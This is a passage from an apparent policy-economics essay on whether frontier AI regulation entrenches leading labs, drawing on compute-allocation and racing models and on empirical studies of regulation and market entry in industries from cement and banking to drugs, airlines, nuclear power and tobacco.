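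A hypothetical example shows the rough size of the effect of the chips alone. The leading labs use 60 units of computing power and their rivals use 40. A rule halves the rivals' use, which frees 20 units. If the supply of chips is fixed and nobody else buys the freed chips, the leading labs end up with 80 units, a third more than before. Gan (2026) assumes in a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute. On that assumption, the leading labs' research becomes about 15% faster if they use the new chips as they used the old ones.

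But when the rivals buy fewer chips, the price falls and chipmakers produce less than they otherwise would. The table below assumes that the leading labs buy 1% more chips for every 1% drop in price.

| Fall in chip output for each 1% drop in price | Units the leading labs gain | Rise in their compute | Rise in their pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 33% | 15% |
| 1% | 7.5 | 12.5% | 6% |
| 3% | 3.3 | 6% | 3% |

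The top row is most accurate for the first year or two, since factories take years to build and their owners want to keep them busy. But cloud companies and buyers in other industries would take some of the freed chips, and others would be in the wrong place or tied up in long leases.

Compute also grows so quickly that a one-off gain doesn't last. In both of Gan's papers, compute doubles every six months, so the leading labs would have had a third more about two and a half months later anyway. In the equations for the three-lab race, a third more compute shortens the 18-month takeoff to about 16.4 months if the labs still spend half of their compute on research.

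If one of the three labs closes and the other two split its chips, each of them gets 50% more compute. Under the same equations, the takeoff then lasts about 25 months if they cut research to 11% of their compute, as Gan's two labs do, and less than 16 months if they keep spending 50%. So whether the frontier slows or speeds up depends far more on the share of compute the remaining labs choose to spend on research than on who gets the chips. That choice has less evidence behind it than any other part of the model.

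Gan's companion paper is mainly about a different transfer of chips, within a single lab that initially devotes 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. A regulator that wants more safety research has to take compute from one of the other two uses. Taking it from capability research slows the frontier, but taking it from customers delays no new capabilities and, in the baseline scenario, still lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%.

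If more than 63.5% of total compute could serve customers once the takeoff is over, customers lose least when all the needed compute comes from their share. Below that threshold, some should come from capability research too. This assumes that a lab can move chips freely between uses. Gan cites a filing in which Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool". The model has only one lab, which faces a deadline instead of rivals, but it gives critics a better mechanism for step 5 than the freed chips do. A leading lab could obey a demanding safety rule and shift the whole burden to its customers without slowing its research.

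### Researchers and money

Training skilled researchers takes longer than making chips, so it is more realistic to assume a fixed supply of researchers. Suppose 1,000 people can do frontier research, the leading labs employ 600 of them, and a rule eliminates the jobs of 200 of the others. If all 200 joined the leading labs, those labs would have a third more researchers. But some would start companies that the rule exempts, move abroad or return to universities. If half joined, the leading labs would have a sixth more researchers.

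Even then, the frontier might not move much faster. Arrow suspected that individual talent matters much more to invention than the firm does. If so, a researcher who changes employers contributes about as much as before. The frontier gains most when the researchers who move had been repeating work the leading labs had already done, and a challenger that is catching up probably employs many of them.

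The supply of money is less fixed than that of chips or people. Investors who would have backed a challenger can invest in any other industry, and a leading lab that could already raise what it wanted has little use for their money. A lab with fewer rivals should earn more, though, and could pay for research without persuading outside investors. Schumpeter made this argument, and Arrow countered that the same profits give the lab something to protect. If chips and people are scarce, extra money mostly raises their price.

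### Whether fewer labs could agree to slow down

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses the exchange to introduce a model of why such an agreement is hard to reach.

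An agreement to slow down should be easier to keep with fewer labs. Three labs form only three pairs that have to trust each other, while ten form 45. A lab that breaks an agreement among ten can take customers from the nine others while bearing a tenth of the danger, compared with half in an agreement between two.

An agreement that leaves out an important lab also achieves much less. In Gan's three-lab race, if one lab cuts its research almost to nothing, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%. This achieves 27% of the risk reduction that would come from applying the same limit to all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, however, expect competitors to slow down too if one company credibly commits to caution, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

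*Racing to Ruin* models two companies that advance a technology at a fixed speed until they stop for good. They always take it at least as far as a monopolist would, because a rival's progress never reduces, and may increase, the return on a company's own progress. In several versions of the model, though, they don't go much further. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, and Fudenberg and Koh say the argument extends to more than two companies. If each learns only after a long delay that the other has stopped, or suspects that the other never will, it can be rational to race until disaster strikes. Whether companies can observe each other therefore matters at least as much as how many there are.

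In a later model, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two companies speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, g, which is some fraction of a company's top speed, and disaster becomes possible only when the better company's technology gets ahead of it. Let λ measure the danger of racing, α how strongly a company's own progress raises its profit, and β how strongly its rival's progress lowers it. Keeping pace with safety can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither company gains by changing course alone, if

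λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

and racing can be one if

λ ≤ (1 − g)α

With g at one half, α at 2 and β at 1, companies always race if λ is below 0.5 and don't race indefinitely if it is above 1. Between those values, either outcome can sustain itself, and both companies would be better off keeping pace. In one example from this range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced, which is enough to keep both companies racing.

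Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress. A company gains by cheating if it can develop a model in secret for long enough before its rival finds out, and in the middle range the agreement fails once that delay exceeds a certain length. A transparency law that revealed internal capabilities could therefore help slow the frontier without ordering anyone to slow down. Both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers concentrate on two companies, so they support the case for a smaller field only indirectly.

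A rule that removed challengers would also miss those outside the regulator's reach. In the equilibrium where both companies keep pace, a company that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader usually waits. The leading labs would no longer have to wait for the challengers the rule removed, but the remaining ones could still race to catch up.

A small group of labs may also agree on something other than speed. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan expects no slowdown from it, because each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up. A group small enough to agree on a research limit could also agree on prices. Gan thinks competition law should treat these two kinds of agreement differently,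 but doesn't claim that exempting research limits would be harmless.

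## Statistical studies of regulation, company size and entry

A fixed compliance cost keeps out only companies that were already close to not entering. Its effect on entry depends on how much compliance costs companies of different sizes and how many of them give up because of it. Economists have measured both in industries other than AI, mostly American ones.

### What companies of different sizes spend

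Critics usually assume that compliance takes a bigger share of a small company's budget than of a large one's. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, tested this with official surveys of about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014, which record how many people each workplace employs in each occupation and what they earn. They matched the surveys to a database of 19,636 work tasks, 829 of which they classed as related to regulation. Compliance officers, for example, spend 34.3% of their hours directly on such tasks by this reckoning. For each company they then calculated

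compliance share = wages paid for regulation-related tasks ÷ total wage bill

The average company spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance under their strictest definition and 3.33% under their broadest, which includes tax paperwork.

The share of wages that companies spend on compliance rises with size up to about 500 employees, then falls. In the version published in the *Review of Financial Studies*, Trebbi and Zhang estimate that the share at the peak is 47% higher than at the smallest companies and 18% higher than at the largest. (The abstract of the 2023 draft gives about 40% for both comparisons, but its main text agrees with the published figures.) If the smallest companies spent 1% of their wages on compliance, companies with 500 employees would spend 1.47% and the largest about 1.25%. The smallest companies therefore spend the smallest share, and the critics' premise that the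 share falls as companies grow holds only above about 500 employees.

The draft attributes the curve's rise to exemptions that small companies lose as they grow. It attributes the fall to fixed costs, because a large company can give compliance work to specialists instead of spreading it among people with other jobs. Trebbi and colleagues found no sign that differences in how inspectors treat large and small companies explained the pattern, which is weaker in manufacturing and utilities than in finance or retail.

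These findings complicate the arguments of both sides in the AI dispute. Exemptions seem to work for the companies that get them, as defenders of frontier rules would hope. But compliance costs are highest, relative to size, for a company that has outgrown its exemptions and can't yet keep a specialist department busy, and that description fits a challenger to the leading labs better than a start-up.

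The method is poorly suited to measuring effects on entry, because it covers only existing companies and leaves out the one-off cost of learning the rules and setting up systems, as well as profits lost to delay. It also excludes outside lawyers and auditors. In industry surveys cited by Trebbi and colleagues, outside advisers account for only 2.8% of compliance spending in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but a company of ten people with no lawyer on staff probably relies on them much more, in which case the estimated share for the smallest companies is too low. The same job may also involve more paperwork at a small company. The researchers checked this against 14 million job advertisements and found that, within a given occupation, mid-sized companies still asked for the most compliance skills.

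### New companies across American industries

The compliance costs of surviving companies don't show which others stayed out of the market. To study entry, most researchers have compared industries using RegData, a database from the Mercatus Center. It counts words such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited" in US federal regulations and estimates which industries each passage concerns.

Bailey and Thomas (2015), in *Regulating Away Competition*, combined RegData with census figures for 215 industries from 1998 to 2011. They tested whether an industry had fewer new firms in years when its rules had grown, after allowing for permanent differences between industries and nationwide changes from year to year. The table gives their estimates for a 10% increase in regulation.

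| | All companies | Small companies | Large companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| New firms | −0.5% | −0.4% | −0.6% (could be chance) |
| Closures | −0.1% (could be chance) | 0.0% (could be chance) | −0.9% (borderline) |
| New hires | −0.9% | −0.5% | −0.9% (could be chance) |

The first row doesn't support Bailey and Thomas's conclusion that regulation hurts small companies more than large ones. The estimate for large companies is bigger, and it fails the usual test of significance only because it is less precise. The row doesn't show that the two groups differ. The second row is better evidence for entrenchment, because large companies close less often as rules accumulate, though that result is only borderline in the main analysis.

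In the data, the average industry had 348 "firm births" a year among companies with 500 or more employees. Very few companies start that large, so most of these births are probably new branches of existing businesses. A rule that reduces them may therefore be leading chains to open fewer branches, which is different from protecting those chains from rivals.

The estimated effect is small, whatever is counted as a birth. Federal regulation grew by 24% over the period, as measured by this version of RegData. According to these estimates, that growth reduced the number of new firms by 1.2%, or about 30 a year in an average industry with about 2,500 new firms a year.

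*Is Regulation to Blame for the Decline in American Entrepreneurship* (Goldschlag and Tabarrok, 2017) found no significant relationship between regulation and the start-up rate, meaning new workplaces as a share of existing ones. The estimated effect was slightly positive. The two George Mason University economists used a later version of RegData and covered 75 broader industries from 1999 to 2013. They suggested that regulation could help new businesses by making customers more willing to try them, as when health rules reassure diners about an unknown restaurant. AI regulation could help little-known AI companies in the same way.

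These results may not conflict, because the second is too imprecise to rule out the first. Its margin of error for a 10% increase in regulation runs from a fall of about 0.13 percentage points in the start-up rate to a rise of about 0.26. The effect that Bailey and Thomas reported would be a fall of about 0.05 points, well inside that range. Goldschlag and Tabarrok mainly wanted to know whether regulation explained the decline in American start-ups, and both studies suggest that it explains very little. The start-up rate fell by about 15%, from 13.7% in 1980 to 11.7% just before the 2008 recession, far more than a regulatory effect of one or two per cent would explain.

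Chambers, McLaughlin and Sherouse (2020), in *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Dynamism*, ran both analyses on the same five sets of data and traced the disagreement to how each pair measured entry. Goldschlag and Tabarrok's equation assumes that a rule takes the same number of percentage points off the start-up rate in every industry, while Bailey and Thomas's assumes that it deters the same proportion of founders everywhere. If a rule takes two points off start-up rates of 4% and 10%, it halves entry in the first industry but cuts it by only a fifth in the second. Chambers and colleagues find Bailey and Thomas's assumption more reasonable, and it seems closer to the entry condition. When they let the effect on the start-up rate vary by industry and year, more regulation went with fewer start-ups. Mercatus published both their paper and Bailey and Thomas's, and McLaughlin helped to create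 RegData. That is no reason to dismiss the work, but it makes Goldschlag and Tabarrok's null result, which came from the same university, more interesting.

The word count is less reliable than any of these equations. In 2005 Congress exempted oil and gas facilities from some environmental rules. Trebbi and colleagues found that the industry's compliance share then fell sharply, as expected, but its RegData score rose because writing the exemption added words. Random errors in measuring regulation would tend to hide a real effect, but systematic errors like this one could bias the estimate in either direction.

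### Do companies still go where the profits are?

*The Failure of Free Entry* (Gutiérrez and Philippon, 2019) examines whether entry still responds to profit, rather than whether regulated industries have fewer entrants. It measures profitability with Tobin's Q, a company's market value divided by the cost of its assets, which is roughly V ÷ K in the entry condition. When Q is high in an industry, more companies should enter.

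From 1974 to 1998, the number of companies tended to grow faster in industries with a higher typical Q. The coefficient linking Q to growth in the number of companies over the next two years was 0.39. From 1999 to 2016 it was 0.056, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. These figures cover only companies listed on the stock market, so they don't count start-ups that stay private or sell themselves to larger companies. However, Gutiérrez and Philippon report similar declines in broader official data. They found that economies of scale had hardly changed and that measures of new technology didn't explain the decline. Regulation and lobbying fitted the decline better than either of these explanations.

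They also suggest why the earlier studies reached conflicting results. Across all companies together, they too found no significant effect of regulation on the number of firms. But they also compared small and large companies within the same industry, which cancels out anything that affects the whole industry. In that comparison, the number of companies with fewer than 500 employees grew more slowly relative to the number of larger ones as rules accumulated. They say a doubling of regulation goes with 2.5% slower growth a year. Their table seems to imply about 1.8%, because it uses natural logarithms, in which a doubling counts as 0.69 rather than 1. The smaller figure is still a serious disadvantage if it continues for a decade.

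Their most striking result is that, in the most recent decade they studied, companies' profit margins rose after a large burst of new rules in their industry. The rise was about four percentage points relative to other industries, against an average margin of around 13%. In the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, margins hardly moved after such bursts. Capture would produce this pattern, but the calculation uses only the industry with the biggest increase in rules each year, so a decade contributes about ten cases. If banking after the 2008 crisis was among them, part of the rise may simply be banks recovering. The result was similar when the calculation included every industry that gained more than 5,000 restrictions in a year, but that adds few cases.

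### Cement: a rule for new plants

Comparisons across hundreds of industries combine very different businesses, such as hairdressing and oil refining. In *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, Ryan (2012) studied a single industry that has more in common with frontier AI, with few companies, very large equipment and high upfront costs.

Cement is heavy and cheap, so most of it goes to customers within 200 miles, and the US cement market is divided into regional markets with few sellers in each. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution, to require every major polluter to have an operating permit. The industry expected the permit to cost each plant $5 million to $10 million. New plants also needed additional environmental testing and certification, priced at another $5 million to $10 million.

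Ryan could not observe the cost of entering the industry, so he inferred it from two decades of company behaviour. In his model, companies decide each year whether to enter, expand or leave, given what their regional rivals are doing. If a market looks profitable and nobody builds a plant, the model implies that building is expensive. He estimated these costs separately for the years before and after the amendments, then simulated the industry under each set of estimates.

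Ryan found that entry costs had risen markedly, while other costs had not changed significantly. The higher entry costs reduced the combined gains of cement buyers and producers by between $810 million and $3.2 billion. Potential entrants lost, but existing producers gained because the reduction in competition was worth more to them than the cost of complying with the law. A conventional estimate, which adds up the engineering costs of compliance and assumes the same companies stay in business, would have shown existing producers losing. It would also have understated the total loss by at least $300 million. Ryan did not count the benefits of cleaner air, so his findings do not show that the law was a mistake.

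Ryan's study is the best evidence in the literature that a modest fixed cost can entrench companies in a concentrated industry. Its weakness is that anything else that discouraged building after 1990 would also show up as a higher cost of entry. For instance, the government took twelve years to settle the new emission limits, and some investors may have been waiting to see them. That delay would still be an effect of the law, but it would come more from uncertainty about the limits than from the law's fees. Imports also rose in the same period, and Ryan accounts for their lasting effect only in regions where they matter a lot.

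The extra certification also applied only to new plants. Existing kilns kept running without it, and their owners seldom needed to build another. A leading lab, by contrast, replaces its main product every few months. If the law requires a test of each new frontier model, the lab has to pay for each one, and its older models lose value much faster than a kiln does. A rule that exempted models already on sale would be closer to the cement case, though even that advantage would fade within a year or so.

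### Staying below 50 employees

An exemption for small companies needs a size limit. In France, a range of labour regulations begins to apply when a company reaches 50 employees. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen, 2023) examines how companies behave as they approach this threshold. ITIF (2021), an American technology policy think tank, summarised a 2019 draft of the paper and says that the data covered more than 150,000 companies from 1994 to 2007 and measured innovation by patent applications.

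The share of companies that innovate drops just below the threshold. Companies there also respond less to rising demand for their products, which would normally encourage invention. To see why, suppose a company with 48 employees has an idea that would add €200,000 a year to its profit and require five more people. Crossing the threshold would cost it €250,000 a year, so it doesn't pursue the idea. If the idea were good enough to double the company's size and add €2 million, the €250,000 wouldn't deter it.

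Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found that the regulation reduces only incremental inventions, which they identified by how often later patents cited them and how novel their text was. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, they suggest this is because a company willing to cross the threshold at all will aim to grow well beyond it. In their 2021 working paper, they estimate that the regulation lowers innovation across the economy by about 5.4%. Four-fifths of that loss comes from companies inventing less, and the rest from there being fewer companies or too many small ones.

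The drop just below the threshold is better established than the national total, which depends on a model of how companies everywhere would behave without the rule. Patents are also a rough measure of innovation, because a company can innovate without filing one. But the basic finding, that companies stay small to keep an exemption, has support beyond the French data and patents. Trebbi and colleagues cite a series of studies, many of them European, in which companies below their most efficient size are too common and mid-sized ones too rare.

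A developer can control quite precisely whether it crosses the coverage threshold of an AI law. It could stop a training run just short of the limit, or put the extra computing into a stage that the law doesn't count. The French result suggests that a developer improving a specialised product might do this, while one trying to reach the frontier would exceed the threshold anyway. If so, a high threshold would prevent some useful mid-range models but wouldn't stop many serious rivals to the leading labs. It would most constrain a company whose best plan was to grow gradually.

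### Banks and privacy law

Even when the law changes suddenly rather than through a slow accumulation of rules, its effects are hard to isolate because something else usually changes at the same time. The United States often gained more than a hundred new banks a year before the financial crisis and almost none afterwards. Small community banks and their supporters blamed the Dodd–Frank Act, the 2010 reform of financial regulation. But interest rates were also close to zero in those years. Low rates narrow the gap between what a bank earns on loans and what it pays depositors, and small new banks depend on that gap.

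In *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2016), Adams and Gramlich, two economists at the US Federal Reserve, tried to separate the explanations. They estimated how bank entry had responded to economic conditions since 1976, then used this to estimate how many banks would have opened after the crisis if the rules had stayed the same. They found that at least three-quarters of the decline would have happened anyway. Regulation could therefore explain at most a quarter of the decline, and the study can't show how much of that quarter it caused. If they had not accounted for interest rates, the collapse in new banks would have looked like overwhelming evidence of entrenchment. Comparing the number of AI start-ups before and after a new law could mislead in the same way if it ignored changes in the price of chips.

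The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is the case people in technology cite most often. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside vendors that supplied them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. Within a week of the law taking effect, websites had cut their use of these vendors by 15% for users in the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and a standard index of concentration among vendors rose by 17%, largely to the advantage of Google and Facebook. The increase came from websites dropping vendors they weren't sure about. Consent requests, the mechanism in the model by Campbell and colleagues, did not account for it. By the end of 2018 websites had reversed much of the cut and the overall rise in concentration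 had disappeared, although it lasted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

### From ordinary companies to frontier labs

Most of these estimates come from businesses that are cheap to start. The average workplace in Trebbi and colleagues' data, weighted to represent the whole economy, has 14 employees. At a company that size, wages are a large part of the budget, and a compliance officer's salary would be a large share of them. A frontier lab spends heavily on chips, so wages might be only $200 million of a $1 billion annual budget. At the average rates of 1.34% to 3.33% of the wage bill, that lab would spend between $2.7 million and $6.7 million on compliance, well under 1% of its budget. AI rules could be much more demanding than average, but they would have to be many times more expensive to matter as much to this lab as ordinary regulation does to a small business.

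The entry figures need even more care. A 0.5% fall in new firms means about 13 fewer a year in an industry that normally gains 2,500. The frontier might see five serious entrants in a decade, so the same fall would amount to a fortieth of a company. At the frontier, it matters whether a rule stops one particular company, and an average across hundreds of industries can't show that. Ryan's approach could, because it models each decision to enter, but it needs many years of data from before and after the rule, which AI doesn't have yet.

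The heavier burden on mid-sized companies does seem to carry over to frontier AI. A threshold that rises with the cost of frontier training, or obligations that increase in stages above the threshold, would reduce this burden, while a single high fee at the threshold would increase it.

The same studies provide much less evidence about how regulation affects the pace of frontier development. Bailey and Thomas, Goldschlag and Tabarrok, and Gutiérrez and Philippon tracked company numbers, jobs and profits. Ryan studied cement makers, whose standard product had to meet the same specification before and after the law. Only the French study measured innovation, and its clearest evidence comes from companies with just under 50 employees, which are typically far from the leading edge of their industry. Gutiérrez and Philippon didn't test whether the higher profits they found after large regulatory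 changes led to more research or less.

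## Histories of industries that need permission to sell or operate

Drug companies need permission to sell a new product, and researchers can count the new drugs that appear before and after a change in the law. The drug industry therefore shows how regulation affects the pace of new products much better than cement or hairdressing does. Medical devices, airlines, nuclear power, aircraft and tobacco have worked under comparable rules, but the evidence on them is patchier and the results are quite different.

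### Prescription drugs after 1962

From 1938, an American company had to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling if the agency raised no objection within 60 days. Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris Amendments in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly outside the United States, had caused severe birth defects. The amendments required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, gave the FDA control over human trials, and ended automatic approval. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, compared the five years before the change with the ten years after it, counting only compounds that nobody had sold before as new drugs and measuring early sales over each drug's first three full years.

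| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Companies with at least one new drug | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Early sales of new drugs | $1,220 million | $739 million | $727 million |
| Four largest companies' share of those early sales | 24% | 25% | 49% |
| Four largest companies' share of all drug sales | 27% | 24% | 26% |

In a 1973 study, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how the number of new drugs had followed demand for medicines from 1948 to 1962, projected that relationship forward, and attributed the entire shortfall from the projection to the amendments. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas object in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that this method attributes the effects of every other cause to regulation. After thalidomide, doctors and manufacturers might have become more cautious even if Congress had not acted. Better toxicology might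 have made testing more expensive anyway, and the easiest discoveries might have run out.

The FDA first argued that only unimportant drugs had disappeared. But there was no agreed list of important drugs, even within the FDA. In *Drug Regulation and Innovation*, Grabowski set out four FDA assessments, whose counts of important drugs for 1959 ranged from four to 21. Peltzman had also estimated that at most about a tenth of new drugs before 1962 were ineffective, far too few to explain a fall of more than half in new drugs.

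Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain to separate the law's effect from the other causes. Thalidomide had harmed British families, and British companies had access to the same science, but Britain didn't require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell to about a sixth of its earlier level in the United States and about a third in Britain. If the other causes reduced productivity equally in both countries, the law roughly halved the productivity of American research. In their more detailed estimates, the law multiplied the cost of each new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which accounts for more than a third of the total increase.

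Those estimates may be too low, because Britain also tightened its safety rules in 1963 and British companies designed many of their drugs with American customers in mind. But the British figures begin only in 1960, so we can't tell whether productivity in the two countries had been falling at the same rate before the American law changed. I trust the direction of the result more than its size.

The table also shows that companies outside the largest four lost the most. Multiplying its third and fourth rows gives each group's early sales. For the four largest companies, these fell from about $293 million before the law to $185 million in the next five years, then recovered to $354 million in the five after that, at least before adjusting for inflation. For all the other companies together, they fell 60%, from $927 million to $373 million. A few best-selling drugs could account for much of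 the largest companies' recovery. Their share of all drug sales barely changed, because new drugs had become a much smaller part of the market.

Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, again used British trends as the comparison, but estimated the effect separately for companies with large and small research budgets. Small companies suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest had only moderate declines, and they gained more in sales from the loss of competitors than they lost from those declines. This strongly supports step 4 of the critics' argument but not step 5, because the companies that gained from the rule also became less productive in their research.

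Large companies could also test and sell new drugs abroad first. Grabowski and Vernon report that fifteen large American companies tested about half of their new compounds abroad first in 1974, whereas before 1966 they had tested virtually all of them at home first. A company with foreign subsidiaries could earn money from a drug in Britain, and learn more about it, while the FDA was still reviewing it.

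After 2017, the FDA lowered the barriers to generic drugs, which are cheaper copies of existing ones. *Peltzman Revisited* links that change to more entry and lower prices. In its model, easing the rules for generics also discourages the invention of new drugs, although consumers still gain overall.

### Medical devices and the cost of going first

Earlier studies had found that the first company to seek approval for a new type of drug had an advantage with the regulator. Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School found the opposite for medical devices. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), she calculates that the first device of its kind spends 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than later ones, which implies a wait of about 28 months for the pioneer and 21 for a follower. The delay costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market. According to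 a Smith School of Business account of her work, it also equals 16% to 21% of the time a pioneer can expect to have the market to itself.

The pioneers seem to have been waiting largely for the FDA to decide what to ask for. The novelty of the technology explained little of this delay, and reviews became much shorter once the agency had published objective guidelines. An AI regulator that had to invent a test for each new capability could similarly delay the first lab to develop it, which would usually be a leading lab, and its followers would benefit. But Stern also found that small companies were less likely to be pioneers, probably because the wait was hardest on them. The delay can therefore help challengers catch up while also discouraging them from taking the lead.

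The FDA puts medical devices into three classes by risk. In a survey of mostly young companies cited in *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025), getting a device through the FDA cost an average of $75 million in the strictest class and $24 million in the middle one. Rogers compared established types of device that the FDA moved to a less strict class with similar types that it left alone. After a move from the strictest class to the middle one, patent filings and applications to the FDA rose by 140% to 315%, and the number of new entrants by 600%.

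These percentages start from very small numbers. Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, points out that the flow of new devices rose by 2.3 a year from a base of 0.5, and that only about 30% came from new entrants. Established companies had evidently been holding back many products too. Small and inexperienced companies increased their innovation most, so the strict rules had probably both protected established companies and slowed them down. Serious injuries did not rise significantly. But the FDA relaxed these rules for familiar devices whose risks it understood, and a new frontier model does not fit that description well.

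The tests required for approval can give buyers useful information, a benefit that a count of new products misses. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared Europe with the United States, where testing requirements were stricter, and found signs that buyers learned something valuable from the extra tests.

Europe has since become stricter. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev, 2026) reports that certification now typically takes 19 to 22 months. It concludes that the demand for evidence determines which companies can take part in the most regulated areas more than it slows the whole industry. Those areas grow more slowly than wearables and digital health, which are younger markets and might have grown faster under any rules. Manufacturers have also said in surveys that they are moving their first launches out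 of the European Union, much as American drug companies once moved their trials abroad.

### Four decades without a new trunk airline

From 1938, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which American airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. It gave the 16 existing airlines permanent rights to their routes. Over the next four decades, it turned down nearly a hundred applications and admitted no new trunk carriers, the airlines that flew the main long-distance routes. *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency* (Jordan, 1975) estimated that some fares were 50% to 100% higher than they would have been without the board.

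The columnist Erick Erickson uses this record as a warning about AI in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). The record is the clearest example of entrenchment in any of these industries, but Congress had passed the law largely at the airlines' request, and partly to limit competition. The board wasn't testing whether new airlines were safe, which was another agency's job for most of the period. Its history shows what can happen when a regulator may refuse an applicant because the market already has enough companies. An AI licensing law wouldn't have to grant that power, but Erickson's comparison would fit one that did.

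The protected airlines couldn't undercut one another, so they competed by offering more flights, better meals and newer aircraft, and they replaced their propeller planes with jets within a few years. None of the six industries comes closer to step 5, with a closed group of companies racing on whatever the regulator had left free. Nobody can say whether the airlines would have bought jets even sooner in an open market. They did less well on cost, and GAO's *Factors Affecting Concentration in the Airline Industry* (1988), a statement to Congress, credits deregulation with introducing fare competition.

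Congress abolished the controls on airline routes and fares in 1978, and new airlines arrived quickly. The five largest carriers' share of passenger revenue fell from 60% in 1977 to 55% in 1981. Then the established airlines changed how they operated and sold tickets, and GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that this made entry harder again. In The American Prospect (1992), a supporter of deregulation who had helped launch the airline Air America in 1984 recalled that even its efficient aircraft couldn't compete with the established carriers' "sophisticated competitive weapons." *Why Did Airline Deregulation Produce Today's Industry Structure?*, a student paper from the early 1990s, counts more than 150 bankruptcies and 50 mergers after 1978.

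Part of the problem was access to airports. GAO's *Airline Deregulation* reports that two decades after deregulation, the newer airlines still held few of the take-off and landing slots at four crowded airports, including Chicago O'Hare and New York's LaGuardia. Abolishing a licence lets companies enter a market, but it doesn't give them the scarce resources they need to survive. For an AI company, the equivalent resource would be a large supply of chips.

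### Nuclear power, where the established builders suffered too

For decades, an American electricity company needed one permit to build a nuclear reactor and another to run it, so it could spend billions of dollars before it knew whether it would get the second. Long Island Lighting Company spent about $6 billion on its Shoreham plant, which never went into commercial service because state and county officials refused to help plan an evacuation. Requirements also changed during construction, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so builders had to redo finished work.

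The rules on nuclear reactors did little for the companies that already made them. American electricity companies eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1978, and Westinghouse and General Electric lost their domestic market for new ones. Having few rivals did not help them once their customers could burn coal or gas instead.

It is much harder to say how much of the decline regulation caused. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates made long projects very expensive to finance. Many companies also ordered customised designs and started building before the drawings were complete. South Korea had its own licensing system, but it built a few standard designs repeatedly and reported stable or falling costs.

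The United States later introduced a single licence for building and operating a reactor. Georgia Power and its partners received one in 2012 for two reactors at the Vogtle plant, but still finished about seven years late and at more than twice the original cost estimate. NuScale, a newcomer that designs small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million preparing its application for design approval. It applied at the end of 2016 and received its final certification in January 2023.

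### Aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

Boeing and Airbus make nearly all of the world's large airliners, and every new design needs a certificate from a safety regulator. A new airliner can also cost more than $10 billion to develop, and only a few models can sell enough to repay that. Lockheed got its L-1011 TriStar certified but lost so much money on it that it left the airliner business. The Canadian company Bombardier got its CSeries certified in 2015, then handed control of the programme to Airbus for a token price. Since regulators had approved both aircraft, development costs and weak sales explain these two exits better than the certification requirement does.

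Certification favours companies whose designs are already certified. Boeing first certified the 737 in 1967 and has certified later versions as amendments, so it has less to prove than a company with no certified design. This also gives Boeing a reason to keep updating an old aircraft. When Airbus offered a more efficient version of its A320 in 2010, Boeing responded with another version of the 737, the MAX, rather than a new design.

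The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have the staff to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises employees of experienced manufacturers to do much of the checking. On the 737 MAX, Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing made it more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know how powerful it had become. Two MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months, and Congress tightened the rules on delegating checks to manufacturers.

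Amodei has proposed modeling AI testing on aviation. An AI regulator would also depend on the labs' knowledge of their own models, and it would probably trust a familiar lab's staff before a newcomer's. A leading lab could then continue at the same pace while the public got less protection than the certificate implied. Independent testers would help if they had enough access to notice a late change like Boeing's.

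### Cigarettes already on the shelf

In 2009, Congress gave the FDA power to regulate tobacco. Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro and sold about half of all American cigarettes, supported the law. Its two largest rivals, Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed it. Cigarettes on sale on February 15, 2007 could stay on the market without a review, but a newer product needed the FDA's permission or had to be substantially equivalent to an older one. The law also restricted advertising, which a new brand needs more than Marlboro does.

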